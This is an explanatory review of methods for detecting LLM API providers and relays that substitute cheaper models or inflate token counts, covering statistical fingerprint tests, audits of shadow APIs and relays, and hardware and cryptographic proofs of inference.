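*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this wider hypothesis. The test needs only the returned text and a reference copy of the model. The idea is that an honest difference in settings makes all of a host's answers slightly more or less typical of the named model, while partial substitution adds a few very untypical answers.

The auditor first measures how surprising each answer is to the reference model. The surprisal of a token is −log of its probability, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal. The reference model also gives the surprisal that one would expect at each position, H, and its variance, σ². For an answer with tokens 1 to L, the score is

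z = Σ (surprisalₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

If an answer's total surprisal is 12 above the expected value and the standard deviation is 3, its z-score is 4. Answers from the named model should have z-scores around zero, and few should exceed 3.

Next, the auditor allows for the host's unknown settings. Raising the temperature in the calculation makes unlikely tokens less surprising and lowers the scores. The auditor tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one at which the scores add up to nearly zero. This corrects for most differences that affect all the answers, but a few answers from another model will still stand out, so the auditor counts the answers with z above 3.

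Mei and colleagues set the threshold for this count by simulation. They ran the named model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, varying the temperature, precision, system prompt and repetition penalty. For each configuration, they found the count that honest audits exceed no more than 5% of the time, and they used the highest of these counts as the threshold. In one setting the threshold was 7 out of 200 answers, so a host with 8 untypical answers would fail.

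Mei and colleagues required a false-alarm rate of at most 0.10 for every honest endpoint. This is stricter than limiting the average, which could stay low even if the test constantly flagged one honest host. Across 26 endpoints offering Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B, the highest rate was 0.069. Without the penalties, the test would have flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits. The researchers classed these endpoints as honest based on documentation and a short probe, and nobody has independently confirmed that they were.

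The next table shows the power when a host diverts 10% of its requests. Short answers had up to 30 tokens and long ones up to 400.

| Named model and answer length | Substitute | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.6-27B from another host | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B from another host | 0.69 | 0.93 |
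| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B, short | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B, long | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A substitute from a different model family is easy to detect, but the previous release of the same model is much harder. If a host diverts 10% of 200 requests, the substitute produces about 20 answers. About 8 of them must look very atypical to exceed a threshold of 7, and an older version of the same model may not produce that many. The zero in the fourth row is a serious gap because it concerns the same older model as the row above. How a host serves the substitute can evidently matter as much as which substitute it uses.

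An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes of computing on one chip. Mei and colleagues also gave model equality testing and the rank-based test the same wide set of honest configurations. Neither test detected any 10% substitution on short answers with 200 requests. This result is plausible because a threshold high enough to pass every honest configuration leaves little power for tests that respond to small shifts in all the answers. However, Mei and colleagues adapted both tests themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful.

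API-TAIL has had less testing on quantization and reasoning. Services that ran Qwen or Gemma at 4 bits passed almost every audit on short answers. On long answers, the Gemma services failed between 2% and 53% of audits, though the service with the 53% failure rate also added its own system prompt. The short-answer experiments ran with reasoning off. For a model that reasons before answering, the auditor would also need the reasoning text, because the probability of each answer token depends on it. Most open-weight hosts have little reason to withhold that text.

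### What it costs to detect partial substitution

Detecting partial substitution takes far more requests than detecting a complete swap. Suppose the auditor gives each response a score, and a complete swap would raise the average by d standard deviations. If the host diverts only a fraction f of requests, the average rises by f · d. The number of responses the auditor needs is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² / (f · d)²

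The 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.842 to a power of 80%. The formula assumes that the auditor has enough reference responses to know the honest average almost exactly. With d equal to 0.5, it gives these figures:

| Requests diverted | Shift in the average score | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 standard deviations | 25 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 99 |
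| 25% | 0.125 | 396 |
| 10% | 0.05 | about 2,470 |
| 5% | 0.025 | about 9,890 |

If the provider diverts a tenth as many requests, the shift is a tenth as large. The random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of responses, so the auditor needs a hundred times as many responses to detect the smaller shift. If the reference sample is only as large as the service's sample, each sample needs twice the number of responses in the table.

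The number of prompts the rank-based test needs also grows as 1/f², where f is the fraction of requests diverted. Zhu and colleagues prove that this number is inversely proportional to the squared distance between the observed distribution of r and a uniform one, and that distance is f times what it would be if every request were diverted. At 2,470 prompts with 100 reference answers each, the auditor would have to generate 247,000 answers.

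API-TAIL's results fit the rule too. If the diverted fraction falls from 10% to 5%, the auditor should need four times as many requests. In all eight combinations of model and substitute with short answers, the power at 10% with 100 requests was within 0.1 of the power at 5% with 400. The test needs only hundreds of requests, instead of thousands, when a typical answer from the substitute has a score far more than half a standard deviation from the honest average. Choosing a better score therefore helps more than sending more requests, because doubling d cuts the number needed by three quarters.

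All these figures are for a host that diverts requests at random. A host that uses a cheaper model only when its chips are busy may divert 10% of all requests in a day, but half of the requests sent during the busiest fifth of the day. An auditor who tests only during those hours needs 99 responses instead of 2,470. The auditor does not know the hours in advance, so it makes sense to analyze several periods separately and set a lower false-alarm rate for each.

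Wu and colleagues designed part of their test for such uneven service. They sent 20 long probes to each of seven services running DeepSeek models and kept the result of every run, not just the average. Services with more extreme deviations tended to have lower pass rates on long programming tasks, but the deviations had little connection with scores on science questions. Seven services are too few to establish a cause, but the pattern would make sense because a task that requires many model calls is more likely to include a bad one.

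If the host can recognize the test prompts, it will divert none of them, and no number of requests will be enough to detect the substitution. Wu and colleagues point out that a fixed public list of prompts fails against a host that looks them up, and that a secret list works only until it leaks. Prompts drawn from the customer's real work are harder to recognize. The rank-based test and API-TAIL require only one answer per prompt, so a customer who has saved its ordinary traffic and the settings it used could test answers that the host gave before any audit began.

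## Testing a closed model or a reseller without the weights

The tests for open-weight models all rely on a copy that the customer controls. Customers can't run a closed model such as Claude Opus 5.5 themselves, so they have to get reference answers from an API. What they can learn from those answers depends on who is selling the model.

### Finding something to compare against

When a relay sells a closed model, the developer's own API can serve as the reference endpoint. This comparison assumes the developer is honest, which is reasonable because the relay has promised whatever the developer sells under that name.

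The customer should collect the relay's answers and the reference answers at about the same time, because developers update their models and change how they run them. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) collected one set of reference answers two to four days after the answers under test, and 3 of 24 honest sessions with Claude Sonnet failed, compared with about one expected at a 5% false-alarm rate. The sample is too small to prove much, but collecting both sets together costs nothing extra.

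When the developer is the seller, the customer has no independent reference to compare the service with. A cloud host may offer the same model, and a difference between the two services would be worth asking about, but the host also got the model from the developer.

The customer can still save a set of answers from the first day as a baseline, along with the prompts, settings and model version used. Sending the same prompts each week will reveal a change in the service. But like the monthly check of reasoning counts, this can't distinguish fraud from an ordinary update or show that the provider served the named model on the first day.

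A tester can also compare a developer's models with each other. If the developer secretly routed requests for Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Haiku 5.5, the two endpoints would give the same distribution of answers at very different prices. This check costs little to run, but it only catches a substitute that the developer also sells openly as a separate model.

### Building a fingerprint from random choices

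A text-only fingerprint can be as simple as a record of how often a model gives each possible answer to a few short prompts. This works because language models are bad at choosing at random. When Tian asked Google's Gemma-3-27B for a random digit in new conversations, it answered 3 in 94% of them. Other models tend to give other digits. Asking hundreds of times is cheap because each answer is only a few tokens long.

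Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, built a test for relays on this idea:

1. The auditor writes five prompts, each asking for a choice from a short list of options such as letters, numbers or colors.
2. The auditor sends each prompt 1,000 times to the reference endpoint and counts the answers. Answers in the wrong format form a category of their own.
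3. The auditor sends each prompt 50 times to the relay, for a total of 250 requests.
4. For each prompt, the auditor calculates Pearson's chi-squared statistic, χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected. The expected counts are those that would occur if both services shared the same proportions.
5. The auditor converts each statistic into a p-value and combines the five.

For example, a prompt might offer three colors. In 1,000 responses, the reference endpoint returns blue 700 times, green 200 times and red 100 times. In 50 responses, the relay returns blue 20 times, green 20 times and red 10 times. If both services had the same underlying proportions, the relay would be expected to return blue about 34 times, green 10 and red 5. The chi-squared statistic is 19.9, and a relay serving the same model would produce a value at least that high only about once in 20,000 tests.

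To combine the p-values, the auditor calculates

T = (1/J) · Σ tan(π(½ − pⱼ)), and then p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

where J is the number of prompts and pⱼ is the p-value for prompt j. This formula gives most weight to the smallest p-values. If four prompts have a p-value of 0.5 and the fifth has 0.001, the combined value is 0.005, so a single revealing prompt is enough to flag the relay.

Miao and colleagues substituted each of 16 models for each of the other 15, giving 240 combinations. The average combined p-value was between 0.001 and 0.0001 for most of them. The hardest substitution to detect was Tencent's hy3 in place of GLM-5.3, with an average of 0.005. Models from the same family, including the two Claude models, were also clearly distinguishable.

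The researchers measured the test's accuracy for four of the models. With 50 answers per prompt, it was right more than 99.5% of the time. That figure averages the results for one honest service and 15 substitutes, so the false-alarm rate for the honest service could still be as high as 8%, compared with a target of 5%.

An audit cost between $0.003 for DeepSeek's Flash model and $0.048 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Collecting the reference answers cost another $0.06 to $0.96, but an auditor can reuse them until the developer's service changes.

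Because the test is so sensitive, it can also easily flag a relay that serves the right model. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and tried 26 changes to its settings. After minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits, but the other three models often failed. After moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lowercase, DeepSeek's model passed at most 1% of audits. A customer whose relay is flagged should ask what the relay adds to requests before concluding that it serves a different model.

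The researchers also turned reasoning off, or set it as low as possible, to keep the answers short. A relay that runs the right model but limits its reasoning on harder requests could therefore pass the test.

### Setting the number of requests in advance

Some pairs of models are much easier to tell apart than others, so a fixed 250 requests will often be more than the auditor needs. With IRIS, the method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, the auditor first runs a small pilot on known models to decide how many requests to send to the suspect service.

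The test prompts the model for a coin flip, a digit, a number in a range or a short random sequence. Software converts each reply into 179 measurements, such as the frequency of each symbol and the lengths of runs of repeated symbols. A classifier trained on replies from known models then estimates the probability that the reply came from the claimed model. The score is −log of that probability, so replies less typical of the claimed model score higher.

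The auditor averages the scores of m replies. The ranking error is the chance that m replies from an honest service look less typical than m replies from the substitute. It shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each additional reply:

error ≈ A · e^(−I·m), so m = ln(A/δ) / I

Here A is a constant, δ is the error the auditor will accept, and I measures how much each reply helps to separate the two models. The pilot estimates A and I. If A is 0.5 and δ is 0.01, the auditor needs 8 requests when I is 0.5 and 79 when I is 0.05. The pilot averages at most four replies at a time, and projections from so few tend to be optimistic, so IRIS uses a cautious estimate of I.

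The researchers tried this on six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, which are hard to tell apart. With an average of about nine requests, IRIS met the target error for 87% of the pairs of models, compared with 73% when every pair got the same number of requests. The choice of prompt mattered more than the length of the reply. Some prompts asking for random sequences separated the models with 95% reliability in one request, while a prompt asking for a single coin flip did not do so in 48 requests.

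An average is less useful when the substitute answers only some of the requests. In this case, IRIS counts "tells", which are replies the claimed model would rarely write. If the substitute writes them often, a few are enough to detect it. The number of requests needed then grows roughly as 1/f, where f is the diverted fraction, compared with 1/f² for tests based on averages. For a typical pair of distinguishable commercial models, about 64 requests were enough to separate the scores when f was 5%, and 32 when it was 10%. The complete audit needs more requests because it also has to control false alarms.

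The researchers tested the complete audit on 17 models available through OpenRouter. They mixed real replies from two models to imitate a relay that diverts 30% of its requests to another model. With 80 requests, the audit detected the mixture 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. That average covers only the 218 of 272 possible pairs whose replies differed enough in a preliminary check. If the audit missed every mixture from the other 54 pairs, the average over all pairs would be 68%. Many of those 54 pairs are closely related models, and a cheaper related model is a natural choice for a relay operator who wants to avoid complaints.

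IRIS also detects differences that may be innocent. In a live comparison of providers running the same open-weight model, it distinguished the providers in 14 of 15 pairs. The researchers attributed this to quantization and differences in the software that runs the model.

### Naming the substitute and estimating its share

An auditor who has fingerprints for several models can also look for the one that best explains the relay's answers. Miao and colleagues assume that the relay's answers follow the mixture

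P = (1 − π) · P(claimed model) + π · P(substitute)

where π is the share of requests that go to the substitute. They try every candidate and every share, and choose the combination that makes the observed answers most likely.

In simulations where the substitute answered every request, the test identified it 63% of the time with one answer per prompt, 98% with five, and every time with 30. When the substitute answered half of the requests, the estimate of its share was typically off by 6 percentage points with 250 requests and by less than 2 points with 2,500.

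IRIS estimates the share from the tells:

share = (t − t₀) / (t₁ − t₀)

where t is the fraction of tells in the relay's replies, t₀ the fraction for the claimed model and t₁ the fraction for the substitute. If these are 20%, 2% and 62%, the estimated share is 30%. When the auditor has no fingerprint for the substitute, t₁ is unknown, and setting it to 100% gives a lower bound of 18%. IRIS can still flag a substitute it has never seen, but its power in the 30% test fell from 0.85 to 0.78.

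| | IRIS | Miao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate models | 17 | 16 |
| Requests per audit | 80 | 250 |
| Requests diverted in the test | 30% | 100% |
| Result | average power of 0.85 on 218 of 272 pairs | over 99.5% correct decisions for four models |
| False-alarm rate | 1.7% measured | 5% target |
| Cost per audit | roughly $0.001–$0.015, at the other test's cost per request | $0.003–$0.048 |

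Estimates of the share of requests sent to a substitute model are less certain on a real relay. Miao and colleagues simulated the relay's answers from their stored fingerprints, so the substitute was always a model they had fingerprinted, and it received a constant share of the requests, chosen at random. When their method assumes full substitution, it returns the closest match among the fingerprinted models, even if the true substitute isn't one of them.

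### What shadow APIs delivered

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies commercial shadow APIs, which it defines as services that resell closed models in restricted regions, use their own credentials and don't document where requests go. Many of their customers can't buy from the developer, so they can't collect their own reference answers.

The researchers started with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 AI conferences. They found 92 projects that called language-model APIs, and 21 of these used a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the shadow APIs' addresses and found more projects and services, ending up with 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. People with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time of writing.

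These figures measure how widely researchers use shadow APIs, not how often the services cheat. The search started from academic papers and could find only services named in public code, so it reveals little about what companies use.

Zhang and colleagues then audited three of the services between September and December 2025, chosen for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. They tested eight models on each, 24 endpoints in all. Their fingerprinting tool, LLMmap, sends a set of prompts and finds the known model with the most similar answers. For 11 endpoints (46%), that was not the model the service named. Another three matched the named model, but only loosely. In a trial on six endpoints whose models the researchers knew, the tool wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. At a 3% rate, false alarms would explain fewer than one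 of the 11 mismatches.

Not all 11 mismatches look like attempts to save money. In four, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same family. One service's GPT-5-mini, for example, looked like the more expensive GPT-5. Other mismatches are more consistent with cutting costs. At two services, DeepSeek's reasoning model looked like its version without reasoning, and at two, GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

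The GPT-5 result is puzzling because those two endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model with 9 billion parameters should have done much worse. The services may have sent the mathematics problems and the fingerprinting prompts to different models, or the fingerprint match may be wrong.

The largest loss of quality occurred in shadow APIs that passed the identity test. All three had fingerprints that matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they scored about 37% on medical exam questions, while the official model scored 83.8%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning turned off or sharply reduced, though they couldn't confirm this.

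The 46% figure applies to three popular services in late 2025, and Zhang and colleagues do not extend it to the other 14. The audit also can't show whether the services behaved the same way before or after.

### Twenty relays, tested twice

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and a wider range of relays. They bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 from 20 services, ten that charged less than the developer and ten that charged the same or more. They found the services through chatbot recommendations, community lists and web searches. Each had to have an English interface and, with few exceptions, accept a credit card or PayPal with a deposit of at most $15.

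The researchers used questions instead of a fingerprint. The named model usually answers these questions correctly, and cheaper models usually get them wrong. The researchers had 25 questions for each model and asked each question five times. They flagged a relay if its accuracy differed from the official API's by more than chance would explain.

The researchers first tested the method on mixtures of official answers and answers from a cheaper model. The method flagged every mixture in which Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied a quarter of the answers. With GPT-6 Luna substituting for Astra, it flagged only 4% of mixtures when Luna supplied a quarter of the answers and 78% when Luna supplied half. These rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers had chosen the questions using the same cheaper models' answers.

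In the first round, seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the ten more expensive ones gave significantly different answers for at least one model. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). In the worst case, a relay selling Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official API.

The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model. Nine failed both times, five failed only the first time, two failed only the second time, and 19 passed both times. Several of the five that failed only the first time had been close to the threshold. The official services' scores also varied between collections, from 95.2% to 99.2% for Astra. Nobody has measured how often a result would change between tests if the relay stayed the same.

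One relay that charged the official price for Astra passed the first round but scored 25 percentage points below the official API in the second. It sometimes answered a question about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature correctly and sometimes replied that the prize had not yet been awarded. This is consistent with part of the traffic going to an older model.

Other failures may be unrelated to substitution. Judging by its answers, one relay seemed to have given the model instructions for a coding program. In a pilot, removing one instruction about refusals coincided with a rise in Opus's score from 6 to 20 out of 40. Wu and colleagues therefore report differences in behavior without identifying the model behind them.

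These 20 relays are not a random sample. The researchers added cheap services after a pilot, excluded those that accept only cryptocurrency or lack an English interface, and sent every request from the United States. The results show that noticeable differences are easy to find among relays an ordinary customer might choose, but they don't measure the share of all relays that deliver the wrong model.

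### Tool calls and extra input tokens

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the relays followed instructions about tools. A tool call is a request from the model for the customer's software to do something, such as run a search. In the first round, four relays returned a total of 30 tool calls in response to requests that forbade them, and 24 of these came from one relay. A fifth relay returned two search calls in response to requests that had not offered any tools.

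The official APIs never returned a forbidden call, and none of the relays did in the second round. The researchers couldn't tell whether the relay or the model had caused the forbidden calls. Customers can protect themselves by having their own software reject any call they haven't allowed.

The researchers also checked 3,332 responses to requests about code and software installation for malicious additions, such as harmful commands or lookalike software packages, and confirmed none. The requests were harmless and self-contained, so this doesn't rule out attacks that depend on a long conversation or on access to passwords.

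Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. For one Astra question, the official API reported 36 input tokens and three relays reported more than 4,400, most of them cached. A customer who recounted the tokens would see a large fixed addition to every request. Either a hidden system prompt or a false count could explain it.

Six relays let customers check their account balance, and at all six the charges matched the reported usage to the cent. One of the six reported a large surplus of input tokens, so its customers paid for them. The other four relays with a large surplus offered no balance to check.

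### When another model wrote the earlier turns

All these tests use new conversations, but many customers have long ones. Later turns in a long conversation cost more because each request resends everything before it. Tian describes a relay that sends the first four turns of an eight-turn conversation to the named model and the rest to a cheaper one. In his data, the last four turns contained 79% of the input tokens, and switching models after the fourth turn saved the relay 52% to 61% of its costs.

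Such a switch is hard to detect because a model imitates the style of the text it continues. Tian trained a classifier to recognize models by their writing and applied it to the first reply after the switch. When DeepSeek replaced Claude Sonnet 5.5, the classifier caught 72% of the replies, compared with 97% when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation. When Claude Haiku 5.5 replaced Sonnet, the corresponding rates were 54% and 87%. Training the classifier on conversations with a switch raised the 54% only to 62%.

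Tian had other models rewrite the earlier turns to find out what the second model was imitating. Rewording the turns removed much of the effect. When the rewrite copied a third model's style, the second model's reply became more like the third model's. This imitation could mislead a customer who moves a conversation from one honest service to another, because the second model's answers may look like the first model's.

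Random-choice prompts caught every substitute, even after a switch, but they can also flag the genuine model, because a long conversation changes its choices. The digit Gemma picked most often, for example, changed from 3 to 7. When Tian compared answers from long conversations with a reference from new ones, the test flagged the genuine Claude Sonnet in 28% of sessions and the genuine Gemma in all of them. A version of model equality testing flagged all nine models he tried, in 55% to 100% of runs.

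Tian's solution is to give the reference the same history. His test, LINEUP, works on one turn at a time. The auditor sends the whole conversation so far, including the relay's own earlier replies, to the developer's API and collects several answers to the latest message. A classifier scores how typical each answer is of the named model, and the auditor ranks the relay's reply among them, much as in the rank-based uniformity test:

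u = (number of reference answers with a lower score + V) / (m + 1)

Here m is the number of reference answers and V is a random number between 0 and 1. With four reference answers, u is below 0.2 if the relay's reply scores lowest. An honest reply will score lowest one time in five, so a single turn is weak evidence. The auditor therefore combines turns with Fisher's statistic, −2 Σ ln u, and flags the relay if the result for four turns exceeds 15.5. If u is 0.1 on all four turns, the statistic is 18.4 and the relay is flagged.

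Tian tested LINEUP on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with three substitutes for each. After four turns, it caught 81% of the 240 sessions with a substitute and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the 160 sessions without one. The 16 reference answers cost about $0.45 for Sonnet and $0.12 for Sol. A version that compares the meaning and style of whole answers, instead of ranking a single score, caught every substitute with a 5% false-alarm rate.

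LINEUP tests ordinary turns of the customer's conversation, which makes it harder for a provider to recognize the test and treat it differently. It catches fewer sessions when the relay switches models only occasionally. In experiments with open-weight models, LINEUP caught about 35% of sessions after eight turns when the relay diverted a quarter of the later turns, and about 78% when the relay diverted half. Tian simulated all of these relays and studied mainly chat, so the rates are uncertain for long programming sessions, where a switch would save the most money.

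## Asking the provider for technical proof

LINEUP and the other tests of closed models use only a service's answers, so they can't count hidden tokens or show which weights ran. A provider can offer evidence from inside its own servers. Researchers have proposed several kinds of proof, which differ mainly in the facts they connect.

### What a proof has to tie together

A complete proof would connect the customer's request, the weights of the named model, the computation that ran, the output the customer received, and the token count on the bill. The provider can run a smaller model if nothing connects the weights to the computation, or add an instruction to think longer if nothing connects the request to the computation.

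The token count is the easiest part of the proof to misjudge. A provider could install a tamper-proof meter that counts every token passing through it and signs the total. For visible text, this proves the count if both sides agree on how to split text into tokens, because the customer has the text and can check that the meter counted exactly that text.

For hidden reasoning, the meter counts whatever tokens the provider feeds it. If the model generated 8,000 tokens, the provider could add 2,000 more from an old request, and the meter would correctly sign for 10,000. CoIn's hash commitments have a similar gap. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a provider could use a cheaper model to write hidden tokens relevant enough to pass CoIn's checks. A valid count of hidden tokens must therefore include only tokens that the named model generated, each chosen given the customer's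 prompt and all the tokens before it.

### Protected hardware and attestation

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor that even the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter while it runs. Cai and colleagues describe how to build an API service inside one:

1. The provider starts a virtual machine in the enclave of an Intel or AMD processor, which protects the machine's memory from the provider's own staff.
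2. The virtual machine opens a secure channel to a graphics chip with its own enclave, where the model runs. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips have this feature.
3. At startup, the hardware calculates a hash of the core of the operating system and its startup files. One of those files contains a program that checks the disk, which extends the protection to the rest of the software.
4. The inference program creates its own encryption keys, so that the customer's connection ends inside the enclave and the provider cannot interfere with the traffic.
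5. The program checks the hash of the model's weights before it uses them.
6. The hardware signs a report that includes the hash from step 3. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with one calculated from the published software.

Cai and colleagues' demonstration service published the signed report, called an attestation, with the model's name, the software's hash, a hash of the encryption key and links to the files needed to check them. Customers should ask a commercial seller for the same items, because a promise of "confidential" inference may cover only the privacy of their prompts.

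The inference program has to be public, but the weights can stay private. Anyone can calculate the hash of an open-weight model. With a closed model, the customer learns only that the same weights always run under the same name. This rules out later swapping some or all of the weights, but the customer must still trust the developer that these are the advertised weights. If the developer published the hash, customers of a cloud host could use it to check that the host runs the same weights.

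Attestation covers the token count only if the attested program does the counting. If that program counts tokens as it generates them and signs the total, the provider cannot inflate the total without changing the program and therefore its hash. If a billing system outside the enclave compiles the usage record, the provider can alter the count without changing the hash.

Cai and colleagues measured how much the enclave slows Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by 2.9%, from 971 to 943 tokens a second. With a single request, it fell by 15%. The first token arrived 6 to 11 milliseconds later. Guo and colleagues cite another measurement, of about 20%, on the same type of chip. The 2.9% figure is the most relevant to a busy provider, but it comes from a model that fits on one chip. Larger models run on many chips that constantly exchange data, and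 protecting that traffic may reduce throughput more.

With attestation, the customer relies on the hardware maker instead of the provider. A flaw in the chip could let someone forge a report. The provider also houses the machines, so it could try physical attacks that an outside hacker could not.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the customer relies on mathematics instead of trusting a chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, a short code that binds it to them without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that running those weights on the request produced that output. Checking the proof takes far less computation than running the model and reveals nothing else about the weights, so in principle the method is ideal for closed models. A proof that covered every reasoning step would also establish the token count.

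In practice, producing such a proof takes much too long. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites 803 seconds for zkLLM, a 2024 system, to prove one pass through the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2. A 2025 system took about 2,646 seconds per token with the 7-billion-parameter version. If zkLLM needed one proof per token, a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days to prove, and the 8,500 output tokens in the illustrative bill would take about 79 days.

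These totals may be too high, because a model can process a finished text in a single pass, and a system that proved only that pass would not need a separate proof for each token. But even 803 seconds is a long time for one request to a small, old model.

Rounding is another obstacle, because these proofs require a computation with exactly one correct result and graphics chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run. According to Guo and colleagues, existing systems avoid the problem by using only whole numbers, which is inefficient on those chips. A provider would therefore have to slow down its service to offer such proofs.

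### Records of the model's internal state

A model produces long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, as it processes each token. A provider can save a compact record of them and send it with the answer. A verifier with the same weights then runs the model over the finished text, recalculates the activations and compares them with the record. This is typically three to five times as fast as generating the text, because the verifier can process all the tokens at once.

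TOPLOC, a method from 2025, records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and their positions. Karvonen and colleagues report that its fixed threshold misses subtle changes such as quantization. Their alternative, Activation-DiFR, compresses the whole list. Both sides use a shared seed to create the same table of random numbers P, and calculate

f = P · a, and then d = ‖f − f̂‖

where a is the provider's list of activations, f is its compressed version, and f̂ is the verifier's compressed version. A large distance d suggests a different model or different settings. Random compression of this kind roughly preserves distances, so a few numbers can stand in for thousands.

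Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Activation-DiFR distinguished 4-bit versions from the originals almost perfectly using two output tokens. They also tested a subtler change, storing the model's working memory of earlier tokens at 8 bits. Activation-DiFR detected this almost perfectly in the 30-billion-parameter model with about 0.3 bytes of records per token when both sides used the same type of chip, and 7.25 bytes when they used different types. TOPLOC needed about 0.6 bytes with the same type of chip and 32 bytes with different types. Wu and colleagues mention a related method, SVIP, in their study of 20 relays. It combines internal states with a secret verification task.

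None of these methods can show that the named model wrote the text, because activation records show only that the model processed it. A provider could produce the text some other way, run the named model over it once and hand over perfect records.

Even with this proof, the provider has an incentive to use a cheaper model, although Karvonen and colleagues argue that having to run the named model anyway removes it. The provider can write with the cheaper model and use the named one only for the fast pass over the finished text. In the earlier illustration, generation cost $5 per million tokens with the named model and $1 with the cheaper one. If the fast pass costs a third to a fifth as much as generation with the named model, the two steps together cost between $2.00 and $2.67 per million tokens, which saves the provider about half.

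Padding is even more attractive to a provider. With the same figures, billing for 2,000 tokens of pasted filler would earn it about $0.037, compared with $0.040 for tokens that exist only on the bill. Activation records therefore do little to deter providers from inflating reasoning counts.

### Running the answer again with the same random numbers

Re-execution can show that the model wrote the text, if the verifier also knows the random numbers used to choose each token. Many inference engines choose the token i with the highest value of

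zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature, and gᵢ is a random number generated from a seed. A verifier with the same weights, settings and seed should nearly always arrive at the same token. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched when the provider was honest.

Rounding explains most of the remaining differences, because the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the last digits. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large Qwen3 model received the same input 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely token, and produced 80 different outputs. Their method, Token-DiFR, therefore measures how far apart the two choices were:

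δ = z(verifier's token) − z(provider's token)

Suppose the verifier's highest value is 12.1, for "blue", but the provider returned "green". If "green" has a value of 12.0, the gap δ is 0.1, which rounding could easily explain. If "green" has a value of 7.2, δ is 4.9, which rounding is unlikely to explain. The verifier caps extreme values and averages δ over many tokens.

The table compares both methods on the 30-billion-parameter model. It gives the smallest tested number of tokens at which detection was nearly perfect, with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

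| Departure from the agreed settings | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights at 4 bits | 1,000 tokens | 4 tokens |
| Working memory at 8 bits | 10,000 tokens | 16 tokens |
| Different random seed | 100 tokens | not detected |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | not detected | not detected |

Activation-DiFR needs far fewer tokens than Token-DiFR to detect a change in the model, but it cannot check how the provider chose the tokens. Token-DiFR detected the temperature change within a few thousand tokens when the provider and verifier used the same equipment. Token-DiFR's accuracy also depends on which equipment counts as honest. Karvonen and colleagues excluded one common inference engine from the honest group for this model because its deviations were about as large as those caused by the 8-bit working memory.

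If an auditor receives the hidden reasoning and the shared seed, they can check that the model would have chosen each billed token in turn. Filler copied from elsewhere would fail this check, as would a word split into more tokens than the model chose. If the customer picks the seed, the provider also can't generate several answers and bill for the longest.

This method gives an outsider a strong check only when the model's weights are open. The developer of a closed model could run it on its own traffic or give an auditor a copy of the weights. The check is also harder when a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to speed up generation. The server would have to record how it chose each token, and Karvonen and colleagues have not tested the method on such a system.

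Customers of open-weight hosts can already run a limited version of this check without a shared seed by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely token. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues did this with five hosts of Llama-3.1-8B, using 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 output tokens per host. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's resembled the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest host could pass this check by running the right model only when the temperature is zero.

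### Proving a random sample

A provider does not have to prove every answer if it can't predict which ones an auditor will pick. *IMMACULATE* uses random audits to make expensive proofs affordable:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the model at full precision.
2. For each request, the server records the scores behind every token choice. It returns a hash of this record with the answer and the token count.
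3. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. After receiving an answer, the auditor reveals its identity and demands a proof.
4. The provider proves that the recorded scores lead to the recorded choices, and that those choices produce the answer and the token count. The proof also reruns the full-precision model with the same choices and measures how far its scores are from the recorded ones.
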